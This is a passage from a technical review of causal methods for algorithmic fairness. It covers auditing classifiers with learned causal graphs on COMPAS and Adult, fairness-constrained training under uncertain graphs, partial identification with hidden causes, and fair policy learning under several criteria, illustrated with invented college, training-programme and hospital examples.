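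5. **Count the switches.** The auditor feeds the counterfactual records to the model. The positive switch rate is the share of people with a negative prediction whose counterfactual selves get a positive one, and the negative switch rate is the reverse. Each graph gives its own rates, and the auditor reports their average and the interval that contains 95% of them.

Arrows that don't involve S or its descendants may matter little to the audit, so Valério and colleagues also calculate the entropy for S and its descendants alone.

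### Forbidding one arrow

To test the method, Valério and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose sensitive attribute S was set by a coin toss. They trained three classifiers that used two covariates, X₁ and X₂, but not S. They drew 100 bootstrap samples from 800 of the records and ran the audit on the other 200 people. The table shows the results for a gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees. The switch rate is for changing S from 0 to 1.

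| Background knowledge | Graphs in the pool | Entropy, all arrows | Entropy, S and its descendants | Positive switch rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.210 (0 to 0.678) |
| S comes before X₁ and X₂ | 109 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.595 (0.503 to 0.712) |
| A stricter ordering | 100 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.588 (0.500 to 0.704) |
| No arrow from S to X₁ | 209 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.003 (0 to 0.048) |
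| No arrow from S to X₂ | 100 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.187 (0 to 0.644) |

The number of graphs helps explain the rate of 0.210 in the top row. The 100 samples gave two different mixed graphs, which together stand for 327 graphs. With three variables, this is possible only if 91 samples gave a chain, which stands for three graphs, and nine gave a triangle, which stands for six. The other rows imply that the chain was S — X₁ — X₂. S affects X₁ in only one of its three graphs, S → X₁ → X₂. In the other two, X₁ affects S, so changing S changes nobody's prediction. The average of 0.210 therefore mixes many zeros with rates near 0.6, and almost no individual graph has a rate close to it.

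Adding the fact that S comes first removes the graphs in which X₁ affects S, and the switch rate rises to about 0.6. If we instead forbid the arrow from S to X₁, the algorithm points it from X₁ to S, because the two are still associated. That direction is wrong, since S is a coin toss and no covariate can affect it. But in those graphs a person keeps the same X₁ when S changes, and the switch rate falls to 0.003. The other two classifiers gave rates of 0.004 and 0.008.

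An auditor who wrongly forbids a single arrow can make an unfair model look fair, and the narrow interval does not reveal the mistake. Valério and colleagues say this result indicates an absence of discrimination "with confidence", given the assumption. They want practitioners to see how different assumptions change the verdict, and the experiment shows this well. It also shows why readers need to know which arrows an auditor ruled out.

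Restrictions leave the algorithm fewer graphs to choose from, so entropy can fall whether they are true or not. If the auditor specified the whole graph, entropy would be zero. In the simulation, entropy for S and its descendants was lower under the false restriction (0.26) than under the true statement that S comes first (0.37). This is a counterexample to Valério and colleagues' suggestion elsewhere in the paper that the data support a plausible restriction if adding it lowers entropy.

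### What agreement between graphs measures

Bootstrap samples come from the same records, so they share the same problems. If region is a common cause that the college doesn't record, and the auditor specifies that race comes first, nearly every sample gives the false arrow S → X, with an entropy near zero. BOSS assumes no hidden common causes and no selection into the data, so resampling can't reveal either problem. Agreement between the graphs shows only that the algorithm's output is stable under its assumptions.

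The same limit applies to the audits of real data. For COMPAS, Valério and colleagues used records of 6,150 Broward County defendants who described themselves as African-American or Caucasian. They trained three classifiers to predict reoffending within two years without using race. In the main audit, race, age and sex came before the other variables and had no links with each other. The algorithm produced 352 graphs.

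| Classifier | White defendants who switch to "will reoffend" if Black | Black defendants who switch to "won't reoffend" if white |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 42.2% (41.7 to 42.3) | 37.2% (36.7 to 37.3) |
| Gradient boosting | 28.8% (28.8 to 28.8) | 28.2% (28.2 to 28.2) |
| Logistic regression | 26.5% (24.5 to 29.1) | 39.1% (37.4 to 41.7) |

Each percentage is a share of the defendants who originally had the opposite prediction. The intervals are narrow partly because they include only the variation between graphs and their fitted equations. Even if the 28.8% had been calculated from all 1,230 people in the test set, sampling alone would give a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

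The restrictions reduced the entropy of the whole COMPAS graph from 0.59 to 0.26 but raised the entropy for race and its descendants from 0.26 to 0.33. The switch rates still hardly differed between graphs. Graphs can differ in many arrows and still lead to the same verdict, so entropy is not a substitute for the range of switch rates.

On the Adult dataset, an audit of three income classifiers without background knowledge suggested no discrimination by sex, with high uncertainty. After the researchers placed sex, race, age and native country before the other variables in the causal order, the audit indicated unfairness to women with high confidence, although entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67. They used only 10 bootstrap samples here, and the restricted search gave 16 graphs, which is a small basis for a 95% interval.

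In both datasets, placing the sensitive attribute first in the causal order makes the algorithm treat any association with later variables as an effect of the attribute, unless other recorded variables explain the association. Inferring an effect this way is safer for sex than for race.

### Constraining the effect of S in a partly known graph

A developer who wants to keep all the covariates can instead train a model to respond less to S. In their 2024 paper, Zuo and colleagues do this for interventional fairness by minimising

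prediction error + k · (difference between the predictions under do(S = 0) and do(S = 1))

where a larger k puts more weight on fairness. In simulations, some values of k gave errors close to those of a model with every variable and unfairness close to that of a model with only definite non-descendants.

The difference must be computable from the mixed graph. Zuo and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when no undirected edge joins S, or an admissible covariate, to any of the remaining variables. The calculus example fails this condition because of the edge S — U. To use the method, the college would first have to settle the question that makes the audit difficult, which is whether race affects region. The effect is either 20 points or zero, depending on the answer.

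In the main simulations, Zuo and colleagues took the missing directions from the true graph. For real data, they assumed that no recorded variable affects a pupil's sex or a borrower's age. Without such an assumption, they suggest listing the possible directions of the edges at S and averaging the unfairness. For the college, the average would be 10 points, which is wrong in both graphs.

Li and colleagues removed the requirement later in 2024. They list every set of variables that could be the direct causes of S, and for each set Z they estimate

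P(prediction | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(z) · P(prediction | s, z)

In the example, the possible adjustment sets are the empty set and {U}, where U is region. The empty set gives an effect of 20 points. Adjusting for region gives zero, because both groups take calculus at the same rate within each region. Li and colleagues penalise the largest estimate during training, so the college would train its model to reduce the 20-point estimate. On the Adult data, their model had an error of 0.375 and unfairness of 0.171, both lower than for a model that used only definite non-descendants.

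This protects people only if the list includes the right adjustment set. In simulations without background knowledge, the method's search for adjustment sets had a precision of 44% and a recall of 27%. When the researchers supplied half of the true arrows, precision rose to 74% and recall to 40%.

### Graphs of clusters

Such errors arise partly because learning a large graph takes many tests of independence, and each can go wrong. Yoichi Chikahara's *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (February 2026) reduces the number of tests by drawing arrows between groups of variables.

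1. The analyst sorts the variables into clusters, such as family background, schooling and test results.
2. An algorithm called CLOC tests for independence between clusters and returns a mixed graph of them.
3. The method lists the sets of clusters that could be the direct causes of S, allowing for undirected edges at S. It drops a set if it would contradict the independences in the data or create a cycle.
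4. It adds other clusters to a set if they are necessary to block every spurious path. This extra step exists because variables within a cluster may connect in ways that the cluster graph doesn't show. If the method can't find a valid set, it splits some of the clusters and tries again.
5. During training, it estimates the effect of S on the predictions with each set and penalises the largest estimate.

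The college can therefore leave the edge between race and region undirected, as with Li and colleagues' method. Chikahara still assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that independences between clusters reflect the graph. The clusters also must not form a cycle, which can happen when related variables are grouped together. For example, parents' income may affect a child's neighbourhood, which may affect the child's income as an adult. Putting both incomes in one cluster would create arrows in both directions between income and neighbourhood.

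Chikahara tested the method on simulated data with three variables in each cluster. With 45 variables and linear effects, its average unfairness was 0.020, compared with 0.040 for Zuo and colleagues' method and 0.052 for Li and colleagues'. With 15 variables, the three methods were much closer, at 0.060, 0.069 and 0.069 respectively. This fits the idea that clusters help most when a graph is large, though results varied a lot between the 20 simulated datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.036 for the average of 0.020.

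The next table gives the results for three real datasets: Adult, a German credit dataset and the Open University's student data. Each entry shows AUC / unfairness, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | All variables, no constraint | Zuo and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.874 / 0.030 | 0.812 / 0.015 | 0.764 / 0.015 | 0.829 / 0.014 |
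| German credit | 0.762 / 0.173 | 0.756 / 0.082 | 0.750 / 0.151 | 0.760 / 0.065 |
| Open University | 0.697 / 0.061 | 0.641 / 0.005 | 0.639 / 0.003 | 0.660 / 0.001 |

The cluster method had the best average accuracy and fairness of the three constrained methods on every dataset. But nobody knows the true graphs for these data, so Chikahara calculated unfairness using graphs from earlier studies. The models do well under those graphs, but the scores don't measure how they would do if, for instance, the usual graph for Adult were wrong.

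### Allowing for hidden causes

All the graph-learning methods so far assume that no unrecorded variable affects two recorded ones. To see what happens without this assumption, suppose that at the college that records region, race may affect region and the two may also share a hidden cause, which affects calculus only through region.

Half the applicants belong to group 0, and 80% of them grew up in the well-funded region, so they make up 40% of all applicants. We don't know where the applicants in group 1 would have grown up if they had been in group 0. If everybody belonged to group 0, the share from that region would therefore be between 40% and 90%. By the same reasoning, it would be between 10% and 60% if everybody belonged to group 1. Changing everybody from group 0 to group 1 could lower the share by up to 80 points or raise it by up to 20. Growing up in the region raises the chance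 of taking calculus by a third, so the effect of race on admission is between −27 and +7 points. If we also assume that belonging to group 1 never helps anybody to live in the region, the range is −27 to 0.

This is partial identification, in which the data and the graph limit the possible values of the effect but don't determine it. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) developed a general procedure for variables with a finite number of values in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*.

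1. The FCI algorithm finds the graphs that fit the data, including graphs with hidden common causes.
2. The analyst removes graphs that contradict background knowledge.
3. For each remaining graph, a sampling algorithm draws thousands of complete causal models that fit the data, each with its own hidden factors and structural equations, and calculates the fairness measure in each.
4. The analyst pools the results and reports the middle 95%.

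Hidden factors could take any number of values, which would make the search in step 3 endless. Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number of values is enough to reproduce both the data and the measure. With four yes-or-no variables linked by hidden causes, each hidden factor needs only 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values.

They applied the procedure to COMPAS scores, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high and comparing African-American defendants with everyone else. After they added background knowledge, a single graph remained. It had no directed path from race to the score, so the direct and indirect effects were zero and COMPAS was counterfactually fair with respect to race. The 95% interval for the spurious part was 23.5 to 27.7 percentage points. In a graph where race has no effect, the spurious part is the whole gap between the groups, which was 25.4 points. The interval is narrow because it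 reflects only the uncertainty in estimating that gap, not uncertainty about the graph.

Valério and colleagues reached nearly the opposite verdict with records from the same county. The main difference between the audits is whether the graph has an arrow from race to a defendant's criminal record. With that arrow, changing race changes the record that a classifier receives, but the record stays the same if the two only share hidden causes. Valério and colleagues also tested their own classifiers and compared Black defendants only with white ones.

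Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious path can still be unfair when an algorithm produces the scores, because the algorithm may infer something like a person's postcode and use it against African-American defendants. They also acknowledge that a different discovery algorithm could give a different graph.

For sex, the interval for the spurious part ran from −12.8 to +15.2 points, so even its direction is uncertain. When several causal models fit the data equally well, the 95% limits also depend on how often the sampling algorithm draws each kind of model. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case.

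A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the verdict. In 2019, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues developed one for counterfactual fairness. As Valério and colleagues describe it, the analyst keeps the graph fixed, varies how strongly the hidden factors are correlated, and calculates a limit on the resulting unfairness. This complements resampling, which varies the graph but assumes there are no hidden causes.

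The result can be a tipping point. Suppose the college with the 6-point gap in test scores gives no bonus and accepts violations of up to 3 points. If S causes some share of the gap, from none to all of it, and hidden causes produce the rest, the college's rule passes as long as S causes no more than half. The college and its critics can then argue about whether S could plausibly cause more than half of the gap, which is easier than arguing about whether the graph is right.

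### What an audit report should state

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that causal models are useful because they make the assumptions behind a notion of fairness explicit, and that notions which conflict with the real causal relationships can mislead. An audit has this advantage only if its report states the assumptions. The assumptions for the rule that admits everyone who took calculus would fit in a short table.

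| Item | Entry for the calculus rule |
|---|---|
| Graphs considered | S → U → X and S ← U → X, and then both with a possible hidden cause of race and region |
| Arrows assumed | U → X, because pupils take calculus after growing up in a region |
| Arrows ruled out | S → A, because the rule doesn't use race; S → X, because race and calculus are independent within each region |
| Other assumptions | No hidden cause of region and calculus; no selection into the files |
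| Range for the effect of being in group 1 | −20 to 0 points without hidden causes, −27 to +7 with them |
| Assumption that drives the range | Whether, and how strongly, race affects where families live |

The reasons for the arrows matter as much as the arrows. A reader can check the software to see whether the rule uses race. But the finding that race and calculus are independent within each region comes from a limited number of files, and it implies a missing arrow only if we assume faithfulness.

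The report should give the result for each graph, or at least for each group of graphs with similar results, before any average. An average of −10 points for the calculus rule would not match the result for either of the two original graphs. If the auditor uses an average, readers need to know where the weights came from. In Valério and colleagues' pool, for example, a sample that leaves more arrows undirected contributes more graphs and so gets more weight, even though it provides less information.

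The auditor can find which assumption most affects the range by changing one assumption at a time and rerunning the audit. In Valério and colleagues' simulation, this would have shown that the verdict depended on the arrow from S to X₁. The auditor should also test any arrow that the model's developer wants to exclude, because the developer has an interest in a favourable result. The report should separate the range across graphs from sampling error, because more records would reduce only the sampling error.

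The calculus rule satisfies conditional parity and fails demographic parity whichever graph is correct, so neither verdict needs a range. For the effect of race, the college would need evidence from outside its files, such as housing records that show whether landlords in the well-funded region turned away families from group 1.

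## Choosing a policy when only the action can be changed

Unlike an auditor examining an existing rule, a decision-maker choosing a new one has to predict what will happen to people under it. In the training example, admitting half of each group left women's employment rate 15 percentage points below men's. To close the gap completely, the office would have to admit every woman and no men, which would put both groups' employment rates at 40%.

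### What a policy can equalise

Write f(s, x, a) for the expected outcome of people with attribute s and covariates x if they get action a. If the office admits these people with probability p, their expected outcome is

(1 − p) · f(s, x, 0) + p · f(s, x, 1)

As p rises from 0 to 1, the expected outcome takes every value between f(s, x, 0) and f(s, x, 1), and no others. The office can therefore give two groups with the same x equal expected outcomes exactly when their intervals overlap. The fixed arrows into R determine each interval's endpoints, and the policy determines only where in the interval the expected outcome falls.

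Now suppose the office must also use the same p for both groups. The gap between group 1 and group 0 is then

(1 − p) · δ₀ + p · δ₁, where δₐ = f(1, x, a) − f(0, x, a)

So δ₀ is the gap if nobody gets a place, and δ₁ is the gap if everybody does. As p rises from 0 to 1, the gap moves in a straight line from δ₀ to δ₁, so it reaches zero only if δ₀ and δ₁ have opposite signs or at least one of them is zero. It does so at p = δ₀ / (δ₀ − δ₁), or at every p if both are zero.

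Here are three invented cases, each with a single value of x.

| Case | Group 0 without and with a place | Group 1 without and with a place | δ₀, δ₁ | Equal outcomes | Equal outcomes and equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.50 | −0.10, −0.10 | Possible | Impossible |
| Crossing | 0.30, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.70 | −0.10, +0.10 | Possible | Possible at p = 0.5 |
| Separate | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.40 | −0.30, −0.20 | Impossible | Impossible |

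In the parallel case, a place adds 0.30 for everybody, but group 1 starts 0.10 lower. Any rule that treats the groups equally, including admitting everyone, leaves a gap of 0.10. The office can bring both groups to 0.50 by admitting all of group 1 and two thirds of group 0, since 0.30 + 2/3 × 0.30 = 0.50.

In the crossing case, group 1 does worse than group 0 without a place and better with one. Admitting half of each group gives both 0.45. In the separate case, group 1 can reach 0.40 at most and group 0 can't fall below 0.50, so no admission rule can bring the gap below 0.10.

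Bian and colleagues prove both conditions in a different form. Their Proposition 1 gives two situations in which equal outcomes are possible, which are the two ways the intervals can overlap. In the first, both groups do at least as well with one action as either group does with the other. In the second, the action helps one group and harms the other, and neither group is ahead under both actions. Proposition 2 is the condition on the signs of δ₀ and δ₁. They add that a policy with both kinds of fairness, which they call doubly fair, is unique, but it isn't unique when δ₀ and δ₁ are both zero.

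### What equality can cost

If the office has a place for everyone, equalizing outcomes can make some people worse off and nobody better off. In the parallel case, group 0 falls from 0.60 to 0.50 while group 1 stays at 0.50. In the crossing case, the doubly fair policy gives everybody 0.45. Admitting everyone would also treat the groups equally, and would give them 0.60 and 0.70.

Suppose δ₀ is zero, so rejected men and women do equally well, but admitted women do worse than admitted men. The only doubly fair policy is then to admit nobody.

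Equalizing the groups' average outcomes lowers the overall average less when places are scarce. Suppose the groups are the same size and the office has places for half the applicants. In the parallel case, admitting half of each group gives averages of 0.45 for group 0 and 0.35 for group 1, while admitting a third of group 0 and two thirds of group 1 gives both groups 0.40. The overall average is 0.40 under either policy, because a place adds the same amount whoever gets it.

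### Getting close to both kinds of fairness

With real data, a doubly fair policy may exist for some values of x and not for others. Bian and colleagues therefore measure how far a policy is from each kind of fairness:

action unfairness = average of [π(1, x) − π(0, x)]²
outcome unfairness = average of [F(1, x) − F(0, x)]²

where F(s, x) is the expected outcome under the policy. They call a policy Pareto fair if no other policy does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. From the Pareto fair policies, they choose the one with the highest value, meaning the highest average outcome.

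An obvious way to find these policies is to minimise a weighted sum of the two measures, but this can miss some of them. Suppose three rules have action and outcome unfairness of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0). With weights w and 1 − w, their sums are 10(1 − w), 6 and 10w. Either 10(1 − w) or 10w is always 5 or less, so the balanced rule never wins. If we instead look at the larger of the two weighted measures, equal weights give 5, 3 and 5, and the balanced rule wins. (Bian and colleagues' own example contains a slip, because one of its three rules is really worse than the others on both measures, but the general point is right.)

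Their method has four steps:

1. For each of ten weights α between 0 and 1, find the smallest possible value of max(α · action unfairness, (1 − α) · outcome unfairness).
2. Among the policies within a small slack κ of that value, find the smallest sum of the two measures.
3. Among the policies that are also within κ of that sum, keep the one with the highest estimated value.
4. Choose the best of the ten resulting policies.

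The slack allows for errors in estimating unfairness from a limited number of records. The value matters only after the fairness measures have narrowed the choice. In the crossing case, the doubly fair policy scores zero on both measures, so it is the only Pareto fair policy. Ignoring the slack, the method would choose 0.45 for everybody even if the office had unlimited places. Bian and colleagues present it as an advantage that the method finds a doubly fair policy whenever one exists, but an office that could admit everyone would have good reason to override the method.

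### Simulated people, car insurance and the training programme

In the simulation by Bian and colleagues, a person's outcome without the action averages 1.5·S + 0.9·X₁ + 0.8·X₂, and the action adds 0.8 less for people in group 1 than for people in group 0 with the same covariates. So at every x, group 1 is ahead by 1.5 if nobody gets the action and by 0.7 if everybody does. Both gaps have the same sign, so no policy is doubly fair. The intervals overlap only if X₁ + X₂ is at most −1 or at least 3.4, which is true of about 20% of the simulated people.

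Bian and colleagues learned policies from 100 datasets of 200 people each and tested them on 5,000 more people. Their method's average outcome was close to that of the best unrestricted policy. With the smallest slack they tried, action unfairness was near zero, and outcome unfairness was similar to that of a method that minimised only outcome unfairness. Methods that targeted only one kind of fairness had lower average outcomes.

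The next table gives their results for two real datasets. Lower unfairness and higher value are better.

| Policy | Insurance: value | Insurance: action, outcome unfairness | Training: value | Training: action, outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value, no fairness limit | −9.38 | 0.33, 1.14 | 0.23 | 0.68, 0.12 |
| Bian and colleagues' method | −10.16 | 0.03, 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09, 0.06 |
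| Action fairness only | −10.22 | 0.00, 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.00, 0.02 |
| Outcome fairness only | −10.34 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32, 0.02 |
| Weighted sum | −10.17 | 0.00, 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.26, 0.08 |

The insurance data cover 18,276 Belgian motor policies, 28% of them held by women. The action is to label a customer high-risk, the value is the company's revenue, and the outcome for judging fairness is the customer's welfare, defined as the negative of that revenue. The method removed most of the unfairness but lowered value by 0.78.

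These results show that the optimisation works, but they are limited evidence about insurance. The dataset has no premiums, so the researchers generated them from the coverage plan, the claims record and an extra 20 that depends on the customer's sex. This means the researchers introduced some of the unfairness themselves. The printed formula also omits the risk label, so it isn't clear how relabelling a customer would change the premium.

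For the training programme, the value is the estimated share of people who go on to work in a startup. Without a limit on places, the best policy was to admit all 335 applicants. Bian and colleagues therefore capped admissions at 179, the number the programme had admitted (50 of the 89 women and 129 of the 246 men). Their policy had a value of 22%, compared with 23% for the best policy under the same cap, and cut action unfairness from 0.68 to 0.09.

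The paper defines outcome unfairness as an average of squared gaps, so the remaining 0.06 corresponds to a typical gap of about 24 percentage points between men and women with the same covariates. Without a fairness limit, the typical gap was about 35 points.

The policy that aimed only at action fairness did better on both measures, with 0.00 and 0.02, though its value was only 15%. On these estimates, Bian and colleagues' policy is not Pareto fair and qualifies only because of the slack, κ. For the insurance data they set κ to 2√(log n / n), where n is the number of records. With 335 records, κ is about 0.26, several times the unfairness of the chosen policy, so in a dataset this small the choice of slack can matter more than the Pareto condition.

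### Where the arrow from S to X comes in

All of this concerns the conditional version of the method, which compares people with the same x. An analyst can estimate f(1, x, a) and f(0, x, a) from old files under the usual conditions, overlap and no hidden common cause of A and R. These estimates do not depend on why the groups differ in X.

The counterfactual version compares f(s, x, a) with f(s′, x′, a), which requires the counterfactual covariates x′. Bian and colleagues calculate these with a formula that attributes the whole difference between group averages to S. In their simulation, S does raise both covariates, and the gaps of 1.5 and 0.7 become 2.585 and 1.135. If a common cause had produced the same differences in X, the correct gaps would still be 1.5 and 0.7.

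This can change which policies count as fair. In the college example, an admitted student with score x graduates with probability x/100, and rejected applicants don't graduate. Among people with equal scores, δ₀ and δ₁ are both zero, so any rule that ignores S is doubly fair. Now suppose S lowers scores in group 1 by 6 points. The counterfactual version compares an applicant who scored 50 with the same applicant scoring 56, so δ₀ = 0 and δ₁ = −0.06, and the only doubly fair policy is to reject everybody. If the gap instead comes from a common cause, any rule that ignores S is doubly fair again, but an analyst who uses the formula would still conclude that the college should reject everybody.

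More data won't correct the error from a wrong arrow. Bian and colleagues prove a limit on how far a learned policy's value is likely to be from that of the best Pareto fair policy. For the counterfactual version, the limit contains an extra term proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of covariates. This term covers errors in estimating the group averages, which shrink as the dataset grows, but not the error from a wrong arrow. The two versions gave almost the same results in the training data, but that doesn't show that the arrow is right.

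### Equalising what the policy adds

Gultchin and colleagues propose two constraints that concern only what a policy contributes to outcomes. Unlike policies for a hypothetical fair world, the constraints use real outcomes. They don't require a counterfactual value of S, so they don't depend on the arrow from S to X.

For the constraint called moderation breaking, they split the expected outcome into three parts:

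f(s, x, a) = b(s, x) + g(s, x, a) + h(x, a)

The policy can't change b (f in the paper), h is an effect of the action that doesn't depend on the group, and g is an effect that does. The policy must keep the average of g nearly equal across groups while maximising the average outcome. It leaves alone any gap in b that comes through S → R or X → R. In the paper's example, a company's outreach campaign can't change which industries different groups prefer, but it can avoid methods that work better for one group than another.

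The split isn't unique, which is a serious problem because the constraint depends on it. In the parallel case, at least three versions fit the data perfectly:

- If b contains the starting levels, h the shared gain of 0.30 and g nothing, every policy passes.
- If g contains the whole gain, a policy must give both groups the same average gain, so it must admit them at equal rates.
- If g contains everything, a policy must give both groups equal outcomes.

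In their appendix, Gultchin and colleagues use a version like the second for actions with two values. They acknowledge that g could absorb the other parts when a neural network estimates all three. They didn't see this happen in their experiments, and they suggest adjusting the network to discourage it. That may make the estimates more stable, but we still can't tell from the data which split is right.

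An analyst could instead fix the split by convention, for example by measuring g relative to a reference group. In the crossing case, if group 0 is the reference, g is an extra gain of 0.20 for group 1, and group 1 gets no places under the strictest version of the constraint. If group 1 is the reference, group 0 gets none. So the convention needs a moral justification.

One test of the constraint used data from a programme for premature babies with low birth weight. The action is the number of days in the programme, S is the mother's race and the outcome is a cognitive test score at age three. A strict constraint gave children of white mothers fewer days and other children more. Loosening it raised average scores, mostly for the children of white mothers. The families had chosen their own number of days, so a real policy based on such data would have to account for hidden causes such as parents'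 free time.

The other constraint, equal benefit, requires the change from the old policy to the new one to have the same distribution in each group. Suppose nobody had a place before. In the parallel case, admitting everyone adds 0.30 to both groups' averages and leaves the gap at 0.10. In the crossing case, the office can admit all of group 0 but only 60% of group 1, because a place adds 0.50 for group 1.

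Equal benefit can therefore preserve an existing injustice. In the crossing case, it keeps group 1 at 0.50, although admitting everyone would raise them to 0.70 without making group 0 worse off. Gultchin and colleagues intend it for situations where existing differences are legitimate, such as tax relief for working mothers, or where the available actions can do little about them. They regard the choice as a value judgement that an algorithm shouldn't make. For a life-saving treatment, for instance, one may simply want to save as many people as possible.

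Equal benefit is also hard to verify, because nobody can observe the same person under both policies. The researchers assume normal distributions, calculate the highest and lowest possible values for each group, and require these limits to match across groups, which doesn't guarantee that the distributions match. On a dataset of New York schools with simulated funding decisions, the constraint had almost no effect on average outcomes. But only 7% of the 345 schools were majority-white, and the estimates for that group looked implausibly high.

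### Equalising group averages

*Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2023) compares whole groups instead of people with the same x. It defines action fairness as demographic parity plus the rule that the policy can't use S. This is stricter than Bian and colleagues' version because decisions can't depend on covariates in a way that reveals S. A neural network first recodes the covariates so that another network can't predict S from them, and the policy then uses only the recoded values.

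They offer two criteria for fairness in outcomes, which they call value fairness. Envy-free fairness requires the groups' average outcomes to differ by no more than a chosen amount. Max–min fairness maximises the worse-off group's average outcome. Both leave the arrows S → X, S → R and X → R unchanged but count the gaps that come through them, whatever the cause. Doubt about S → X therefore doesn't affect these criteria either.

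The researchers simulated 3,000 loan applicants, with these average outcomes:

| Policy | Everyone | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Action fairness only | 1.01 | 0.02 | 1.43 |
| Action fairness and a penalty on the outcome gap | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| Action fairness and max–min fairness | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Action fairness alone nearly doubled the gap, and almost all of the loss fell on group 0, which was already behind. Adding max–min fairness closed the gap by halving group 1's average. Group 0 averaged 0.73, no better than its 0.74 under the unrestricted policy, although Frauen and colleagues write that max–min fairness improved the result for the worse-off group. The lack of improvement follows from their Lemma 1, which shows that, without a limit on places, an unrestricted policy that can use S already gets the best possible average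 for each group.

A small example in their appendix is an even stronger argument against requiring equal actions. The outcome is 1 if a student's salary rises, 0 if it stays the same and −1 if it falls. Students with low grades do better without a loan. Among those with high grades, a loan raises men's outcome from 0 to 1 and lowers women's from 1 to −1. Low and high grades are equally common in both groups. Lending only to men with high grades gives men and women an average of 1 each. If the lender must treat the sexes equally and equalise their average outcomes, the best policy lends to a third of all students with high grades, and both averages fall to 0.67.

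A lender may have no choice, though. Frauen and colleagues point to American laws on credit and housing that forbid decisions based on sex or race, and they say the choice of criterion depends on the institution and its legal setting. That is a reason to obey the law, but the people it protects aren't necessarily better off in this example.

They also applied the method to 24,646 people from an Oregon experiment with free public health insurance. The outcome was what people paid for their own medical care, scored so that higher is better, and S was sex. The differences were small. The score for men, who benefited less, was 0.101 with no fairness limit, 0.093 with action fairness, and 0.100 with max–min fairness added.

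### Equal treatment for equal benefit

A doctor with too few operating slots might ignore the gap in outcomes and ask only who would gain most from surgery. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, define a person's benefit as

f(s, x, 1) − f(s, x, 0)

Benefit fairness requires that people with the same benefit have the same chance of treatment, whatever their S. The decision-maker treats those with the highest benefit first and holds a lottery at the cut-off, with the same odds for each group. The researchers prove that this policy satisfies benefit fairness and has the highest possible average outcome. Like the other methods, this one changes only the arrows into A.

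In their invented example, a hospital can operate on half of its cancer patients. Severity x runs from 0 to 1, and surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by x/3 for both sexes. The hospital therefore operates on everyone with severity above 0.5. Men's cancers are more severe on average, so 75% of the men and 25% of the women get surgery.

Another criterion, principal fairness, requires equal treatment rates for men and women among the patients whom surgery would save. The hospital's policy violates this criterion because it treats seven eighths of these men and half of these women. But no hospital can identify these patients, since that requires knowing how each person would fare both with and without surgery. Plečko and Bareinboim show that even with unlimited data, one generally can't tell whether a policy meets the criterion without assuming that surgery never harms anyone.

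The main objection to benefit fairness is that the benefit may result from something unfair. In the example, women have less severe cancers because regular screening catches their disease earlier. If the hospital decides this path shouldn't affect who gets surgery, it can use causal benefit fairness. This replaces a woman's benefit with the one she would have if her severity had the same rank among men. The hospital could also set separate cut-offs for men and women to keep the gap in treatment rates below a chosen limit.

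| Rule | Men treated | Women treated | Extra survivors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest benefit first | 75% | 25% | 125 |
| Gap in treatment of at most 20 points | 60% | 40% | 122 |
| Women's benefit adjusted for screening | 50% | 50% | 116 |

The last column follows from the survival chances in the example. With the adjustment, nine fewer patients per 1,000 survive, because the hospital operates on women with a severity of 0.3 before men with a severity of 0.7. The adjustment also depends on the arrow from S to X. If men's cancers are more severe only because the men in the sample come from a region with worse air, a woman's severity would be the same if she were a man, and there is nothing to adjust. Plain benefit fairness gives the same answer with or without that arrow.

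Benefit fairness can also be too weak. If everyone in one group gains 0.30 and everyone in the other gains 0.50, no two people from different groups have the same benefit, so any policy meets the criterion. Plečko and Bareinboim describe the criterion as a minimal requirement.

### The same places under four rules

The differences are easiest to see when places are scarce. The next table shows the parallel, crossing and separate cases again, with two groups of equal size and places for half of all applicants. Each cell gives the average outcomes of group 0 and group 1. Equal benefit here means that both groups gain the same amount on average, compared with nobody having a place.

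| Case | Equal treatment | Smallest outcome gap | Equal benefit | Highest benefit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.35 | 0.45, 0.35 |
| Crossing | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.49, 0.39 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| Separate | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.57, 0.27 | 0.50, 0.40 |

Max–min fairness without equal treatment gives the same results as the smallest-gap column. In the separate case, giving every place to group 1 gives both the smallest gap and the highest average, so an office that cares about outcomes doesn't have to trade one for the other unless the law requires equal treatment. In the crossing case, the office has to choose between 0.45 for both groups and a higher average of 0.50 that leaves group 0 with no places.
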